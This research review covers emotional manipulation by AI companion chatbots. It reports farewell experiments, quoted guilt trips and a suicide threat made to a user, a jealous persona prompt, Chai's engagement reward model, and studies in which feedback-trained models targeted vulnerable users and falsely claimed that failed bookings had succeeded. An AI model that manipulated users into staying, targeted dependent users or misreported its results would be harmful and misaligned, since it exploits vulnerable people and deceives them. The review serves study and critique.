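| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. Hinting at something the user had not yet been told worked best by a wide margin.

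The paper's headline is that manipulative farewells increased engagement "by up to 14×". This figure comes from the messages. People who received the hint sent 3.37 more messages than the plain-goodbye group, and the researchers compared that increase with the group's average of 0.23:

$$\frac{3.60-0.23}{0.23}\approx 14.7$$

The 14× figure for messages is large because the baseline is tiny. An average of 0.23 means that at least 77% of the plain-goodbye group sent nothing more, as one would expect after a friendly farewell. If everyone in that group had sent one message, the same 3.37 extra messages would have been an increase of about 3×. The increase was about 6× for words and 5× for time, so msg global is mistaken in applying the 14× figure to words.

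The hint kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds, during which they wrote about 15 more words. That is a big effect for one sentence, but a small amount of time.

The app test and the experiment together give a rough estimate of how much time users lose. Suppose Dan says goodnight to his companion, Mia, every evening, and Mia uses each tactic as often as the five apps did on average. If every tactic worked as well on Dan as it did on the participants, he would lose about 15 seconds a night, or an hour and a half a year. Feeling guilty about going to bed, or cancelling plans because Mia seems upset, would probably harm him more than the lost time, but the experiment didn't measure effects like these.

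### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity largely explained why the hint worked. Under all five tactics, angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects.

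The researchers also read 250 of the conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had written at least one more message. Everyone who received the hint showed curiosity, with replies like "Sure what is it?" The arm-grabbing drew the most hostility, and about a third of those participants pushed back. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" About a fifth pushed back against Jessie's plea that she needed them, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

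Participants were more often polite than hostile. Across the 250 conversations, 43% replied courteously, and more than half did after Jessie's plea. One participant whose arm Jessie had grabbed offered to talk again after eight that evening. Three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, so a good part of the extra "engagement" came from people trying to leave without being rude to the chatbot.

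The evidence about why people stay is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work. Participants described their feelings afterwards, so those who had stayed may have inferred that they were curious. A second experiment with 1,160 people strengthens the case for curiosity. The hint raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left expected enjoyment almost unchanged. But participants weren't asked in either experiment whether they actually enjoyed the extra minute, so some may have.

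In the second experiment, half the participants chatted with Jessie for five minutes and half for fifteen, and the hint worked equally well on both groups. A chatbot can evidently exploit someone's curiosity without first building a relationship. But the researchers tested only the hint this way, and we can infer little from ten extra minutes about the effect of a year with a companion. The effect of pleas like "I need you" may well depend on the relationship.

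*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that when a companion seems distressed, it triggers the user's urge to look after others. In this theory, leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone in need. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture" and predicts that a companion's pleas to stay will work better on people who are more attached.

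The experiment with Jessie offers little support for this prediction. The plea kept people for the shortest time of any tactic, and guilt had no measurable effect. But the participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, whereas Replika users in a survey that De Freitas cites felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Testing the prediction would require participants who already care about a companion.

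### Why the best hook carried no penalty

A company might avoid manipulative farewells if they drove customers away. To test whether they do, the researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange on an invented app called Companiona. The user said they were leaving, and the AI replied with a neutral message or one of the same five tactics. Participants then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

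On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 46 after the neutral reply, 70 after the plea and 74 after the arm-grabbing. It averaged 43 after the hint of something untold, which was not statistically different from the neutral reply. The hint also had no measurable effect on whether people would criticise the app or thought the company should be liable or deserved to be sued.

This is probably because the hint sounds like something a friend would say. It is polite, makes no demands and doesn't accuse the user of anything. De Freitas said in an interview that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation (Karpas, 2026, *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*). The experiment only partly supports this, because participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, though they didn't hold it against the company. Noticing the manipulation may still offer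 some protection. De Freitas's talk abstract, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), reports that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity.

The design of this experiment may also have favoured the hint. Participants read a single line and never found out whether the AI had anything worth saying. A user who stays up to hear it and gets something trivial night after night might become much more annoyed. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was also colder than Jessie's plain goodbye had been. The hint might have looked worse next to a warm goodbye.

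If the finding holds up, companies can't rely on complaints and cancellations as warning signs about the tactic that works best. But the apps used that tactic in only about 6% of their replies to goodbyes, which would be odd if someone had tuned those replies to maximize engagement.

### Would it work on real users?

The experiments randomly assigned people to different replies, so the replies almost certainly caused the differences between groups. It is less clear how far the numbers apply outside the study.

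The participants were paid, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye. Real users leave because they have to go to work or want to sleep, which gives them a stronger reason to ignore a hook. In a paid study, "I want to say one more thing" could sound like part of the task, so some participants may have stayed in case they missed something. On the other hand, real users may have feelings for their companion that participants could not develop for Jessie in one session.

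Repetition could also make these tactics weaker or stronger. Users are presumably less intrigued by the tenth "one more thing" in a fortnight than by the first, but their guilt may build up. The experiments collected no data after the chat ended, so they can't show whether manipulative farewells improve retention or shorten the next conversation. They also included no teenagers, who the researchers suspect may be more vulnerable.

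*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This fits the idea that emotional messages keep people talking, but people in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway.

The farewell study is a Harvard Business School working paper, which De Freitas was still citing as a preprint in June 2026. The team replicated the effect of the hint in their second experiment, but with the same chatbot and a similar procedure. They preregistered their plans and published their data and code, though not the conversations with Jessie, so other researchers can check most of the analysis. An independent test on existing users of a commercial app would be far more informative than another study of people new to the chatbot.

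WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye* reports that Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond to questions about the study. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study and couldn't comment. A Replika spokesperson said the company designs its companion to let users log off easily, and that the companion will even encourage breaks. In the test, nearly a third of Replika's replies did not let the user go.

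### What people who date chatbots report

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a September 2026 study by Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington, covers 16 people from seven countries who had romantic relationships with chatbots when they were between 18 and 25. Ten were still in the relationship, and six had ended it.

The researchers recruited through Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and also contacted people who had posted publicly about their relationships. They interviewed each of the 16 participants for about an hour. Thirteen then shared extracts from their chats, guided by prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. The study includes some of the chatbots' actual words, but only those participants chose to share. Because the sample was small and included several unusually committed users, the study can show what companions sometimes do but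 not how often they do it.

Many participants described being coaxed to keep talking. One man told his companion that he had felt down and now felt better, which could have ended the conversation. The companion asked him to say more about how he was feeling and said it had all the time in the world for him. Another participant's companion told him to enjoy his day at school and report back that night. The researchers count both as coaxing, but the second companion let the user leave, and De Freitas's team might well have labelled its message harmless.

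Some companions expressed needs of their own. One woman's companion asked every morning whether she really loved him, and no answer satisfied him. She came to think that he felt alive only while they were talking and might need company more than she did. Nobody was waiting for her between conversations, but De Freitas's theory predicts the sense of responsibility she felt, which developed over a relationship of more than a year.

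Another woman's companion would block her after an argument, and she had to win him back. Doing so used up her daily free messages, and the app then prompted her to pay for more.

Six of the 16 people were dating general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. When one ChatGPT user mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion expressed worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The user immediately asked what was wrong. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) found a similar tendency in four general language models. Across 368 prompts, replies that reinforced companionship were much more common than replies that maintained boundaries.

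Chen and Hiniker's interviews and chat extracts support their point that the chatbots' replies exploit the human impulse to build and look after relationships. The researchers also draw the stronger conclusion that the apps are "designed" to hold on to users, but this evidence can't establish that because it shows what the chatbots wrote, not why.

### Messages to users who are away

Some companions pressure users who have left or are about to leave. EVA AI wasn't among the six apps in the farewell test, but Mozilla's *EVA AI Chat Bot & Soulmate* (2024), a privacy review, recorded its chatbot saying, "I'm so lonely without you. Don't leave me for too long." The chatbot then warned that it might wither away and asked whether the user wanted that.

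This is the "emotional neglect" tactic again, this time about how long the user has been away. The same chatbot pressed for personal information, with lines such as "I'm your best partner and wanna know everything." Mozilla questioned how an app that claims to improve users' mood and wellbeing could do so by pushing them to spend time and money on it. Mozilla didn't report how often such messages appeared or what prompted them. Its review dates from February 2024, so the app may have changed.

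Companion apps can also send notifications to people who have no intention of chatting. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes a woman who was visiting her human boyfriend when her Character.AI companion messaged her to ask where she was and why she was "with a person and not me right now". It added that it could be better than him. She had already started calling her boyfriend her "best friend" in front of the companion because it responded a little better to that. Changing how she talked about her own life is a more serious effect than the few seconds a user loses by ignoring a manipulative farewell.

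### Leaving for good

The most serious case in the study involved the woman whose Character.AI companion had told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with him, the chatbot begged her not to leave and said, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew the character wasn't real, but the threat scared her so much that she is afraid to try another relationship with an AI. The character has a mental illness in the book he comes from, which may explain the threat but hardly excuses it, since a moderation filter should be able to recognise a suicide threat aimed at the user. This happened to one of the six participants who had ended a relationship, which is far too few to estimate how common such threats are.

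A gentler reply can also make people hesitate. Another participant decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but her companion's emotional farewell made her "second-guess everything". She did leave, and when she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her how much it had missed her. Laura Bates's two Replika companions pleaded similarly, and one offered to reconsider its refusal to accept abuse.

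Users can feel guilty about leaving whether or not the chatbot pleads. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes Replika users on the "guilt and shame" of abandoning a companion by deleting the account or leaving it idle. It adds that companions reportedly make this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. Another participant in Chen and Hiniker's study wanted to quit Kindroid but kept going back because he was drawn to the lifelike way his companions waved and moved their mouths when they spoke, so removing manipulative farewells would not have helped him much.

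Companies could make leaving easier. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions on five Reddit forums about losing a companion. It reports that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending, and proposes explicit closure that directs people back towards human relationships.

The Tamagotchi, an electronic pet from the 1990s, died if its owner neglected it, which distressed many children. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* notes that some later versions could grow up, find a partner and move out. Developers could likewise write a happy ending for an AI companion, so that users who are ready to leave don't feel they are killing someone.

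## Is the manipulation designed, or does it come out of training?

Some companion apps send pleading messages to users who try to log off, but it is unclear whether the companies intended this. De Freitas and colleagues, who measured these pleas, leave open whether the messages come from developers' instructions or from the way companies train their models. The researchers also don't know whether the designers realise how common the messages are.

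There are three likely explanations. Companies may write clingy behaviour into their chatbots' personas. They may train the chatbots on engagement or users' approval, which could reward clinging even if nobody intended it. Or the models may imitate clingy lovers in fiction.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Written into the persona | The instructions call for clinging, and it stops when someone deletes them |
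| Rewarded in training | The same model clings more after training on engagement than before, and favours the tactics that keep people longest |
| Imitated from fiction | A model that no companion company has trained clings when it plays a lover, in the style of a story |

A company could test all three fairly easily by sending the same goodbyes, a few hundred times each, to versions of one model with and without the persona, and before and after the training. No company is known to have published such a test, so the evidence is less direct.

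### Clinging lovers in fiction

In the farewell test, some characters wrote, between asterisks, that they grabbed the user's arm. In a later experiment, people wanted to quit an app more after reading that reply than after any other, so a company is unlikely to have chosen it to keep customers. It looks much more like a line from a dark romance, and language models learn from a lot of fiction.

Chai deliberately gave its chatbot extra training on novels and other literature. According to *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the company started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and chose literature because ordinary conversation data had made its replies "bland and uninteresting". Novels presumably contain more characters desperately in love than everyday chat does, but the researchers didn't test whether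 this training made the chatbot clingier.

Models can also manipulate users without a companion company's involvement. In the CompanionSafe tests, ten models received only a character and a conversation, and some still manipulated the user. This fits the fiction explanation but doesn't rule out training, because developers usually train such models on people's ratings of their replies. Even careful ratings by professionals encourage sycophancy, according to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*.

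In the farewell test, the wellness app Flourish never pleaded with users to stay, so companies can evidently keep this behavior out of their products even if models pick it up from fiction. A company that leaves it in has either chosen to do so or not checked for it.

### Clinging by instruction

The clearest example of a persona written to be clingy is Ani, an anime girlfriend that xAI added to its Grok assistant in July 2025. On the day Elon Musk announced the feature, an X user posted what they said were Ani's instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. A copy of the text, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, describes Ani as the user's girlfriend in a codependent relationship, calls her "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and tells her to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

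The text comes from a user's post, so it could be inaccurate. But MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* also attributes the word "codependent" to xAI's instructions, and Ani's behavior largely matched the text. In Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, the reviewer came back after a short break and Ani told him that time moves slowly when he isn't there.

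Instructions can also produce milder pressure. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok revealed the instructions behind several of its characters. One of them, a conspiracy theorist, was instructed to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate", as quoted by Social Media Today. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* complained that her companion "always followed up" with another question, and one sentence in a persona's instructions could be enough to cause that.

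All of this concerns xAI. The instructions behind Replika's default companion aren't public, and on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie another user may have written the character.

### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Chai has explained more openly than any other company how it trained for engagement. Its 2023 method used a reward model, a model trained to score replies.

1. **Collect examples.** Chai gathered 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and recorded how many more messages the user sent afterwards.
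2. **Label them automatically.** In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. Nobody had to read the replies or judge whether they were good for the user.
3. **Train the reward model.** A small language model learned to read the end of a conversation and predict the probability that the user would continue.
4. **Choose a reply.** For each new message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. The reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

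In symbols, the app sent

$$r = \underset{r' \in \{r^1, r^2, r^3, r^4\}}{\arg\max}\; P(\text{user continues} \mid \text{conversation so far}, r')$$

where $r^1$ to $r^4$ are the four candidates. The method left the chatbot's own model unchanged and affected only which of its replies the user saw.

Irvine and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with the reward model or the same chatbot without it. They report that the reward model lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention after 30 days by more than 30%. The retention increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise still have been active after a month, a 30% increase would make it 13.

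Those two headline figures don't belong together, although the paper's abstract links them. In the month-long test, the researchers compared three reward models, trained to predict different things:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
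| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a company that wants people to stay subscribed for months has some reason not to train purely for long chats. The paper is an unfinished draft, with some results still marked "X%", and GPT-J is tiny by today's standards. The results are mainly of historical interest and don't show how Chai trains its chatbots now.

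### Why a guilt trip can win

When a user says goodbye and leaves after the chatbot wishes them goodnight, Chai's labels mark the chatbot's reply as a failure. As a side effect, the reward model learns to give polite goodbyes low scores.

Suppose Dan tells his companion, Mia, that he's going to bed, and Mia's app uses Chai's method. The language model writes four replies, and the reward model estimates how likely Dan is to continue after each one:

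| Possible reply | Predicted chance that Dan continues |
|---|---|
| "Goodnight, Dan. Sleep well." | 15% |
| "Night! Good luck with your manager tomorrow." | 17% |
| "Sweet dreams. Talk soon." | 14% |
| "Already? I'll just sit here on my own, then." | 35% |

The app sends the last one. Nobody told Mia to make Dan feel guilty, and the reward model has no information about guilt. It has only learned that people tend to answer messages like this.

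Selection also makes rare replies common. If the language model writes a guilt trip 10% of the time and the reward model always prefers it, the chance that at least one of four candidates is a guilt trip is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

With 16 candidates, which Chai also tried, the figure would be 81%. So the explanations can combine. A model may learn the guilt trip from a novel, and the company's scoring then makes it three or eight times as common.

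The percentages in this example are invented, but people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment also sent more messages after Jessie's plea than after a plain goodbye. They sent far more after her hint that she had one more thing to say, so a reward model like Chai's would probably learn to score hints higher than guilt trips.

The actual apps don't fit this pattern well. They used the hint fairly rarely, and Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Chai may have changed its method since 2023, and its rivals may train for engagement without disclosing it. Still, this is some evidence that the pleas come mostly from elsewhere, such as fiction or the characters' descriptions.

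### When training teaches a chatbot to leave

Training on users' reactions can also have the opposite effect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose assistant, to earn heart emojis from users. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its scores, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to change the assistant's own model. This goes further than Chai's method, which only chose among finished replies.

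They tested the result on real users, with at least a million messages for each version. The version with the strongest training received 28% more hearts, with the biggest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also said goodbye too often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Even a version with milder training answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day.

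A model trained to earn hearts from users learned to say "bye", because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation and messages containing the word were twice as likely to get one. Chai's reward model was trained on whether users kept talking, so it would have penalised the same goodbye. Companies that train on users' behaviour therefore need to choose carefully which behaviour they reward.

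Training on hearts had a different drawback. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Han and colleagues used a separate safety score to counter this, but safety still declined slightly. A companion company that trained on user approval without such a safeguard could easily produce a chatbot that goes along with abuse.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

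*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can learn to treat users differently. So even if most users dislike being manipulated and say so in their ratings, those ratings may not protect everyone.

The researchers started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model that already had safety training. It chatted with simulated users, played by other language models, and each user gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers used these ratings to train the model, then repeated the process with the updated version.

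In one scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as start using drugs again. Some users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others came across as independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because this earned the highest ratings from both groups.

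The model could also identify vulnerable users from other differences in their descriptions, without a label calling them gullible. A companion app's saved notes about a user may contain plenty of such information. A note that Dan has few friends could help Mia comfort him, but a badly trained model could infer from it that he is unlikely to leave.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some scenarios but backfired in one about booking travel. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped this, but the chatbot began to talk users out of their trips instead, which would be harder to notice.

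Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the model that targeted 2% of users. The farewell study could miss such targeting too. Its simulated user was an ordinary, chatty person, so an app that pleaded only with lonely people might have passed.

Williams and colleagues show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any companion company has produced it. They tested simulated users and built the vulnerable ones to approve of harmful replies. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and were not about saying goodbye. But the researchers reasonably argue that a small minority of real users might reward bad advice, and they cite Chai's paper as evidence that companies already retrain chatbots on their users' behaviour.

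*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) extended the experiment by reusing three of its scenarios and adding less susceptible users to two that had lacked them. In the scenario about political questions, the susceptible users seemed entrenched in their views. In the one about personal advice, their wording suggested that they wanted validation. The study found that safety training could increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on the design of the scenario. A company therefore can't assume that a safe model will stay safe when it is trained on users' approval.

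*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that misaligned behaviour also emerges when language models compete for audiences, which suggests the problem isn't limited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. There is still no public test of whether companion chatbots target their most dependent users in practice.

### Charging for intimacy

Some of the pressure on users must be designed, because someone has to build the software that sends notifications, blurs photos and opens payment screens. When a Character.AI companion messaged a woman to ask why she was with another person, it did so because someone had decided that characters should contact users who were away, even if nobody at the company wrote the message itself.

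Intimate moments are a profitable time to ask for money. TweakTown describes reports that Replika would start flirting and then tell users they had to pay $70 to continue. Users have to decide whether to pay while they are aroused or feel close to the companion, and refusing can seem like rejecting someone. Showing them the price at signup would put much less pressure on them.

In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Replika, partly over these sales tactics. The complaint from the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project alleges that Replika sent users blurred "romantic" images that led to an offer of the paid version when clicked. It also alleges that companions promoted upgrades during emotionally or sexually charged conversations (Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika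 Faces FTC Complaint*, TIME).

According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025), the groups also alleged that Replika's advertisements misstated scientific research and used fake testimonials, some with real people's social media handles. They said several advertisements targeted teenagers, although the app is officially for adults. More broadly, they argued that Replika's humanlike design makes users emotionally dependent.

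These are allegations by campaigners, and the FTC hadn't ruled on any of them when they were published. The claim about blurred images has the best independent support, because dozens of reviewers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study of Google Play reviews described similar sales pitches.

The company's intent is harder to establish. Sam Hiner, who runs the Young People's Alliance, told TIME that Replika's companions were "love-bombing" users to get them hooked. Chow cites a 2023 study in which companions gave presents and steered conversations towards confessions of love, and some users became attached within two weeks. That behaviour could come from a plan to hook people or from a model writing an ordinary romance at high speed. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) found emotional manipulation in 11 stories from users and treats making users feel guilty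 about leaving as a design strategy, but users can't see whether the behaviour they describe was designed.

Replika didn't respond to TIME's questions about the complaint. In response to earlier criticism of the chatbot's behaviour, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told the Washington Post that nobody can "account for every single possible thing that people say in chat" and that the technology had improved a lot. This is a fair defence of an unexpected reply, but it doesn't explain a payment screen, which someone has to build deliberately.

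When Replika restricted sexual content in 2023, Kuyda said that the company's original idea had "never changed" and that the new filters were mainly for safety, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. Many users didn't believe her, partly because Replika's advertisements had been so sexual. The advertisements are good evidence that the company knew it was selling sexual content, even if that wasn't part of the original idea.

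The complaint reached the FTC just as Andrew Ferguson became its chair. He had written in 2024 that regulators should avoid creating "categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He was discussing targeted advertising, but his objection could also apply to a rule against making users feel guilty.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. If it does, a guilt trip that comes out of training, without anyone trying to manipulate users, may not count as manipulation.

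Robert Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions go wrong. For example, a person manipulates a friend by trying to make them feel guilty while knowing they have done nothing wrong. Manipulation in this sense requires an aim, which a company clearly has if it tells a persona to be jealous so that users feel bad about leaving. But Chai's engineers wanted longer conversations, and perhaps none of them thought about guilt. If their reward model happened to select a guilt-tripping reply, there would be no manipulator on Noggle's account, unless the chatbot itself had aims.

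Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such aims by having a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning often included plans to deceive or manipulate vulnerable users, almost always with the justification that this was for the users' own good. But a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show how it arrived at its answer, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about intent.

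Michael Klenk, another philosopher, argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness. Manipulators, he says, choose a way of influencing someone because it works, without caring whether it gives that person good reasons. This fits Chai's method well. The reward model scored a reply by whether the user was likely to continue, so an interesting question and a guilt trip could earn the same score. The people who chose that measure were the careless ones, because they didn't check what it rewarded.

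Another approach is to look only at what the chatbot writes and what happens next. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) lists outputs that steer users towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction" as one category of dark pattern. Outsiders can test for this without knowing what the company intended. But taken literally, the definition could include a companion that people talk to for hours because it's funny.

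*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a more precise method, measuring how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how well they work. The two can differ a great deal. Jessie's plea was more obviously manipulative than her hint, but the hint kept people much longer.

Klenk's account seems the most useful for companion apps. It counts an unplanned guilt trip as manipulation, but not a companion's humor. It also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. In 2023, a company might honestly have said it didn't know its chatbot pleaded with people who wanted to go to bed. Since 2025, the makers of the apps in the farewell study have had published figures on how often their chatbots do this, and they can measure it themselves by saying goodbye to the chatbots a few hundred times.

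## Does companion use leave people better or worse off, and who is most at risk?

Talking to a companion chatbot usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. But in trials lasting two or three weeks, the average user ended up neither less lonely overall nor worse off. In surveys, people who use chatbots mainly for company tend to report lower wellbeing. However, unhappy people are also more likely to turn to a chatbot for company, so it's hard to tell from a survey whether using the chatbot lowered their wellbeing.

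### What randomised trials found

A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to the chatbot at random. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes on one of five activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
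| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger. The drop in loneliness after watching YouTube could be due to chance. The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included them.

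The team then ran a week-long trial. Each day, 314 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, while 362 others only rated their loneliness. The first group's average loneliness score was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 afterwards. This is a small effect, about a fifth of the typical spread between people's scores. Those who never chatted also became less lonely during the week, perhaps because the daily questions felt like someone checking in on them. The chatbot group scored about five points lower than they did, but only right after chatting. That gap didn't widen over the week, so each chat seems to have brought about the same temporary relief.

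The companion's warmth affects how much it helps. In another of the team's experiments, with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with the companion but by only 2.1 after a chat with the same language model instructed to be formal and unemotional. People also felt much more "heard" by the warm version.

To test whether this relief lasts, researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, text a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry, every day for two weeks. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students were in a better mood just after texting Sam, but by the end they were as lonely as the journal writers. Only texting a person reduced loneliness, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for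 Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Sam's messages showed more empathy than the students' did. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it, and the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. A fellow student can also become a friend, and a third of those who texted a person exchanged contact details at the end.

The comparison slightly favoured the humans, because the paired students had briefly met in the laboratory. Most participants weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little room for improvement. With about 100 students per group, the trial could also have missed a benefit as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues measured.

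The 21-day trial of Replika by Guingrich and Graziano supports the same conclusion. Replika users ended up no more or less lonely than people who had played word games. They reported a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5), but the difference had gone by day 21. Chatting may have made them keener to see people, or it may have left them unsatisfied.

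In a longer trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. None of these conditions significantly affected the outcomes.

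Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so both changes might have happened without one. People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, socialised less and showed more emotional dependence. These associations were small, and people weren't randomly assigned to use it for longer, so, as in a survey, longer use may not have caused the differences.

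Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

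The effect was small enough that the study needs replicating, and 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the study isn't direct evidence about companions. But it suggests that a chatbot can reduce human contact even when it isn't playing a romantic partner. Some participants asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

### Are heavy users lonely because they use chatbots?

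For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. The researchers also analysed 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of these users donated, so they didn't rely entirely on what people said about themselves.

Only 12% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Of those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship. People evidently use these chatbots for company more often than they report, or come for entertainment and end up using them for company.

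Overall, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and the gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners. This companionship gap was wider among those who used the app more intensively or disclosed more about themselves.

The link between companionship and low wellbeing appeared whether the researchers relied on people's stated reason, the descriptions or the donated chats. However, the finding about intensive use was significant only when they relied on the stated reason, and the finding about disclosure did not hold up when they used the descriptions.

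The main result has at least three possible explanations. Companion use could make people unhappy, for example by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Unhappiness could lead people to use companions. Or something else, such as a breakup or a job with night shifts, could cause both.

Even a helpful chatbot could look harmful in a survey. Suppose that lonely people score 4 for wellbeing and everyone else scores 6, and that a companion adds 0.3 to anyone's score. If 70% of companion users are lonely, compared with 20% of other people, the averages are

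$$\text{users: } 0.7 \times 4.3 + 0.3 \times 6.3 = 4.9 \qquad \text{others: } 0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 6 = 5.6$$

The users score 0.7 lower even though they have all benefited. Researchers can adjust for loneliness if they measured it before people started using the app, but they rarely have that information.

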